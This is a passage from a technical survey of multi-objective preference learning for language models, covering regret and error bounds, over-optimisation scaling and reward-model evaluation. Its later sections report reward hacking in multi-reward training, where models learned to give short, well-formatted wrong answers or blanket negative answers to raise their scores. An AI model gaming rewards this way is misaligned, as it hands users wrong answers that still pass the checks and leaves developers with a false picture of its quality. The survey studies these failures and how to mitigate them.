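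When objectives conflict, the learner has to use the weights. If two options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), a learner whose choices do not depend on the weights must have regret proportional to $T$ for some users. Cao and colleagues' algorithm adds an optimistic bonus to the ratings but uses the plain average of the observed weights, which need no bonus because the user reveals them whatever the learner chooses.

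Let $\mu_a$ be the vector of average ratings for option $a$, and $\Delta_a$ the amount by which its weighted value falls short of that of the best option $a^*$. For weights that add up to 1, the main terms in the regret bound (Theorem 2) are

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\left(\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}+\frac{m^2\lVert\mu_{a^*}-\mu_a\rVert_2^2}{\Delta_a}\right).$$

The first term comes from errors in the rewards and the second from errors in the weights. Only the first grows with $T$.

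The proof sorts the rounds with a bad choice into two groups, according to whether the estimated weights are within a threshold $\epsilon$ of the true average. When they are, the problem is like one with known weights and slightly smaller gaps between the options, and the standard analysis gives the $\log T$ term. Otherwise, the proof counts the round as a failure of the weight estimate, regardless of the ratings. The probability of such a failure falls exponentially over time. With two objectives and $\epsilon=0.1$, for example, it is at most $2e^{-0.02t}$ in round $t$, so the expected number of failures is below 100 however long the learner runs.

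In a second version, the user gives an overall rating instead of revealing the weights, and the learner estimates the weights by regression. The choice of option now affects what the learner finds out about the weights. Highly rated options can be less informative, because random variation in the weights has a larger effect on their overall ratings. The algorithm gives these observations less influence and adds a second bonus for options that would improve the weight estimate. Cao and colleagues summarise the resulting regret as order $m\sqrt T$. However, the leading term in their Theorem 6 is multiplied by the square root of a parameter $\omega$, which must be at least $m$, so the bound grows at least as $m^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

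Xiong and Singh's setting lies between these two versions. Raters give direct information about their weights, but the amount depends on which responses the learner shows them. The argument that learning the weights adds a constant amount of regret therefore does not apply here.

### Objectives with different rates of feedback

Users may say whether a response was helpful after every conversation, while specialists check a small sample for safety. Suppose that objective $i$ receives a label in a fraction $q_i$ of rounds, chosen at random, and that the comparisons provide good coverage. The error in reward $i$ after $t$ rounds is then of order $1/\sqrt{q_it}$, and the regret without a KL penalty is of order

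$$\sqrt T\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{q_i}}.$$

If two objectives have equal weights and receive labels at rates of 1 and 0.01 per round, the sum is 5.5, compared with 1 if both received a label every round. With a KL penalty, the logarithmic bound scales with the square of this sum, so it is about 30 times as large.

This calculation fails when the rate depends on the response. The argument for optimism assumes that each time the learner produces an uncertain response, it receives a label that reduces the uncertainty. Suppose a response is worth less than the alternative because it is slightly harmful, but raters only comment on its helpfulness. Its bonus for harmlessness never shrinks, so an optimistic learner may keep choosing it and incur regret that grows in proportion to $T$.

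Xiong and Singh's reporting model rules this out because it gives every objective a report probability of at least $1/(e^B+m-1)$. With four objectives, this minimum is 17% for $B=1$ and 0.7% for $B=5$. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by observing every objective in every round. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows several imperfect sources of labels and proves upper and lower bounds that grow in the same way with the number of sources and their total deviation from the truth. But all its sources judge the same underlying reward, so a source that reports often can make up for one that rarely does. None of these theorems bounds the regret for separate objectives whose labels may depend on the response and become arbitrarily rare.

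## How large the bounds are and what experiments show

With realistic values, the basic bound on the loss often exceeds the largest loss any policy could have. It still shows how the worst-case loss depends on the amount of data, the number of features and coverage, and experiments allow some comparison with the theory. Experiments also show losses that the bounds assume do not occur, mainly because training does not always find the policy with the highest learned reward.

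### The basic bound in numbers

For a linear reward model with $d=4{,}096$ features, $n=100{,}000$ comparisons and rewards between −4 and 4, the bound for pessimism is $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$ if we set the constant $C$ and the coverage coefficient to 1 and leave out the confidence term and the factor of 2. Here $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.20. Zhu and colleagues print $\gamma$ with $LB$ in the exponents, which makes $1/\gamma$ about 57 and the bound about 11.5, more than the maximum possible loss of 8. Their proof requires $2LB$, which makes $1/\gamma$ about 2,983 and the bound about 604.

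| Range of rewards | Largest possible loss | Bound with $LB$ (as printed) | Bound with $2LB$ (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 4 | 8 | 11.5 | 604 |
| −2 to 2 | 4 | 1.9 | 11.5 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.9 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.03 |

The factor $1/\gamma$ makes the bound large. If the logistic curve had its maximum slope of 1/4 everywhere, $1/\gamma$ would be 4 and the bound would be 0.81, a tenth of the largest possible loss for the widest range. A narrower range reduces both $1/\gamma$ and the largest possible loss. With the corrected exponent and this amount of data, the bound is at least about 90% of the largest possible loss for every range. For rewards between −4 and 4, a bound of 0.8 requires about 20 million comparisons with the printed exponent and 57 billion with the corrected one.

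The actual error can be much smaller than the bound, which uses the slope at the largest permitted gap. The bound also divides by this slope, whereas the error in large samples is proportional to one over the square root of the slope, because labels are less noisy when one response is clearly better. If every compared pair had a gap of 2, where the slope is 0.105, the root-mean-square error in the predicted gap would be about $\sqrt{d/(0.105\,n)} \approx 0.62$.

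Setting the constant to 1 is realistic, because the explicit constants in Chen and colleagues' bound for linear rewards raise $\sqrt{d/n}$ by only 3% at $\delta=0.05$. But a coverage coefficient of 1 is optimistic. The average of $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ over the compared pairs is exactly $d$, so a typical pair in the data has a coefficient of about 64. The coefficient in the theorem can be near 1 only because it is computed from the best policy's features averaged over prompts.

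If four objectives share the 100,000 comparisons equally, the bound doubles, to 23 with the printed exponent and about 1,200 with the corrected one.

### What a loose bound can still tell us

A developer can compare two plans without knowing the constants in the bound, because they cancel in the ratio. Four times as many preference comparisons halve the bound, whether it starts at 604 or 0.6. Zhu and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so the loss itself follows the same rate on the hardest problems, but it may behave differently on the easier problems that developers face.

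The factor $1/\gamma$ does not appear in the lower bound, but it reflects a real effect. For the same difference in features, comparing two responses with a reward gap of 6 gives about 1% as much information as comparing two equally good ones. Developers should therefore avoid collecting many labels for pairs where the better response is obvious, unless they need those pairs for coverage.

A bound is more useful if a developer can calculate it from the data. Chen and colleagues object that many existing bounds depend on the unknown true parameters or on the complexity of the reward class. Their second theorem gives a bound that uses the learned parameters instead of the true ones. The developer must still know limits on the derivatives of the reward, and the data must still inform every parameter, which is a demanding condition.

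### Simulations of the pessimistic estimate

In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of their four-response example, the policy that maximised the fitted reward remained poor, while the loss of the pessimistic policy fell towards zero. This agrees with their theorem but does not confirm the size of the bound. Even with only three features, $C=1$ and the corrected exponent, $\varepsilon_n$ is about 3.7 at 500 comparisons, the largest number they tried, while the largest possible loss is 1.1. A learner that used $\varepsilon_n$ as its penalty would choose response 3 and lose 0.1 until it had about 670,000 comparisons. The falling loss suggests that Zhu and colleagues used a much smaller penalty than the theorem prescribes.

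In their simulations of learning from rankings, the full-likelihood estimate outperformed splitting each ranking into pairs by a larger margin with rankings of nine responses than with rankings of four. This supports their large-sample theory and their suspicion that the extra factor of $K^2$ in the bound comes from a loose proof.

### Over-optimisation and the amount of data

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation with a synthetic set-up that later researchers have adopted. A fixed "gold" reward model stands in for human annotators. It labels the comparisons used to train a second reward model, the proxy, and then scores the responses produced by optimising against the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting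 policy, and then fell. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no simple law for its effect.

Aouad and colleagues looked for such a law. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and applied best-of-$N$ selection, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They recorded the highest average gold score over all values of $N$.

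This peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log n}$. For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log n}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt n$ and 57.1% for $n$. A $\log n$ curve explained 99.0%, so the two can hardly be told apart. When the gold model's labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, about a third of them changed, and these fits fell to about 95–96%. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log n}$ by only 40%.

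To explain the law, Aouad and colleagues assume that responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. The $n$ comparisons involve at most $2n$ responses and give no information about any others. The best of $2n$ responses is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2n)}$ above average, so no method can gain more than roughly that amount. A policy at KL divergence $K$ from the starting policy can also gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller limit applies, so the useful amount of optimisation grows only with $\log n$.

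This law and the $1/\sqrt n$ bounds describe different quantities, so they need not conflict. The earlier bounds limit the loss relative to a fixed comparison policy, while the peak score also rises because a better proxy allows a larger $N$. Aouad and colleagues did not fit a curve that levels off like $a-b/\sqrt n$. If their peaks lay exactly on the $\sqrt{\log n}$ line, such a curve would explain about 89% of the variation over ten evenly spaced sizes, so it would probably fit less well. A direct test of the $1/\sqrt n$ rate would hold $N$ fixed and measure how far selection by each proxy falls short of selection by the gold model.

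The experiment also trained no policy. It used only best-of-$N$ and a reweighting of the sampled responses in proportion to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which approximates the exact KL-penalised policy. This matches the theory's assumption of zero optimisation error, but actual training can fail in other ways.

### When one reward crowds out another

Studies with several rewards show how large the optimisation error can be. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 mathematics problems. The reward was an equally weighted sum of scores for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. The table gives average scores on three test sets.

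| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| More weight on rewards that are improving | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

With equal weights, the model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. The rewards came from fixed rules, so there was no estimation error, and the theory's bound for exact optimisation is zero. But the model in the third row is better on all three objectives, so training on the plain sum did not reach the Pareto front. It fell short by at least 5 points out of 100 on the equally weighted average. Yuan and colleagues' method has the highest accuracy but a lower average than fixed equal weights (66.7 compared with 75.4), so it is better only if accuracy matters more than the stated weights imply. The same fixed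 weights raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 8.5 to 15.9, so the collapse does not happen in every model.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found similar failures in models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment they rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for responses under 200 tokens.

| Training reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens | Responses both correct and short |
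|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equally weighted sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Summing the rewards with equal weights can fail even when training works perfectly. In Li and colleagues' theoretical model, one action always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time, while another is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. The first earns a total of 1.10 and the second 1.01, so the first is optimal under equal weights. If the developer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, choosing the first action loses 0.64 compared with choosing the second. This loss comes from the wrong weights, so a more accurate reward model would not reduce it.

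Training on the minimum of the two rewards failed because of optimisation. Both rewards are either 0 or 1, so the average minimum equals the share of responses that are both correct and short. Training on the minimum achieved a share of 20.5%, while the last method in the table achieved 33.2%. The minimum's stability under reward errors did not help because the rewards had no errors.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues rewarded negative answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. The smaller model learned to give negative answers almost every time, even when that reward had a weight of only 0.1. Its weighted reward, which it was trained to maximise, was about 0.12, compared with about 0.28 for a model trained on correctness alone. GRPO can cause this by rescaling rewards within each group. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and only one is negative, that response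 receives a rescaled reward of 2.6 whether the weight is 0.1 or 0.001.

*GDPO* rescales each reward separately, and *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes the same kind of correction. *MO-GRPO* found that GRPO neglects objectives whose rewards vary less, for example by making translations more readable but less faithful. Separate rescaling did not fix this in Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, where the larger model still solved only 21.7% of the problems. Rescaling equalises the objectives' influence on training but does not give each one the weight the developer intended.

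None of these failures shows how a policy exploits errors in one reward model learned from comparisons while other objectives hold steady. Yuan and colleagues trained on learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and all three rose together. But they used the same reward model, ArmoRM, to evaluate the results, so the experiment could not detect errors in the model's scores.

### Ensembles and conservative scores

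A developer can train several reward models for the same objective and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose three models give response A scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all give response B 0.5. Ranking by the average score puts A first, while ranking by the minimum, an approximate form of pessimism, puts B first. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which conservative scores of this kind substantially reduced over-optimisation, particularly when labels were noisy.

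The same paper warns that different random seeds or different models do not guarantee different errors. If all three models overrate long responses by 0.3, their scores agree and the minimum is still 0.3 too high. Ensembles can therefore protect against estimation error that varies between models, but they do not remove an approximation error that the models share.

Averaging offers less protection against over-optimisation because it does not penalise disagreement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems using the average judgement of four language models from different families, including itself. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, improved at first and then fell while the average judgement kept rising, so variety among the evaluators was not enough to prevent over-optimisation. The experiment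 did not test using the minimum judgement instead.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that a reward model trained on several attributes is harder to exploit, because the policy has to do well on all of them. It also finds that separating out length alone does not prevent exploitation. However, these reward models often score responses less accurately than models trained on overall preferences, for which more data are available. In the theory's terms, each objective has a smaller $n$ and therefore a larger estimation error.

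### Reward-model accuracy and policy quality

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it ranks the better response higher. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), accuracy was a poor predictor of policy performance among eight strong reward models. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about −0.2, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. For best-of-$N$ selection, the correlation is about 0.35. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eight models.

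The choice of comparisons used to measure a reward model's accuracy can greatly affect how well that accuracy predicts policy quality. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark for individual preferences also predicts policy quality better than other benchmarks do.

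One possible explanation is the coverage term. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* notes that accuracy can mislead when a benchmark's responses differ from those the policy produces during training. Accuracy also doesn't measure errors of scale, which act like a change of weights when a developer adds several rewards together.

A reward model can also rank responses correctly for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write an explanation before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, their accuracy clustered between 73% and 76% and correlated with policy quality at 0.37. A score that also required a sound explanation correlated at 0.95. This fits the distinction between error on the data and error on the policy's responses, because a model that relies on a misleading cue may fail once the policy produces responses where the cue no longer works.

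### The missing test of the number of objectives

None of these experiments tests how the loss from reward errors depends on $m$. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but used a single reward. Li and colleagues went from two rewards to three, but the rewards came from fixed rules, so there was no estimation error to measure. Yuan and colleagues leave larger numbers of objectives to future work. In the experiments described in earlier sections, Xiong and Singh used only two objectives per experiment, and Vu and colleagues changed the dataset along with the number of objectives.

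Researchers could run such a test with the gold-model method, using a separate gold model for each objective, dividing a fixed total of $N$ comparisons among two, four and eight objectives, and measuring the true weighted loss. For equal weights, the general bound doubles between two and eight objectives, while the calculation with shared features and independent errors gives almost no change. Repeating the test with a fixed $n$ per objective would separate the effect of more objectives from the effect of fewer labels for each. Researchers would need to use best-of-$N$ selection or exact reweighting before training any policy, to separate reward errors from the optimisation failures that Li and colleagues found.
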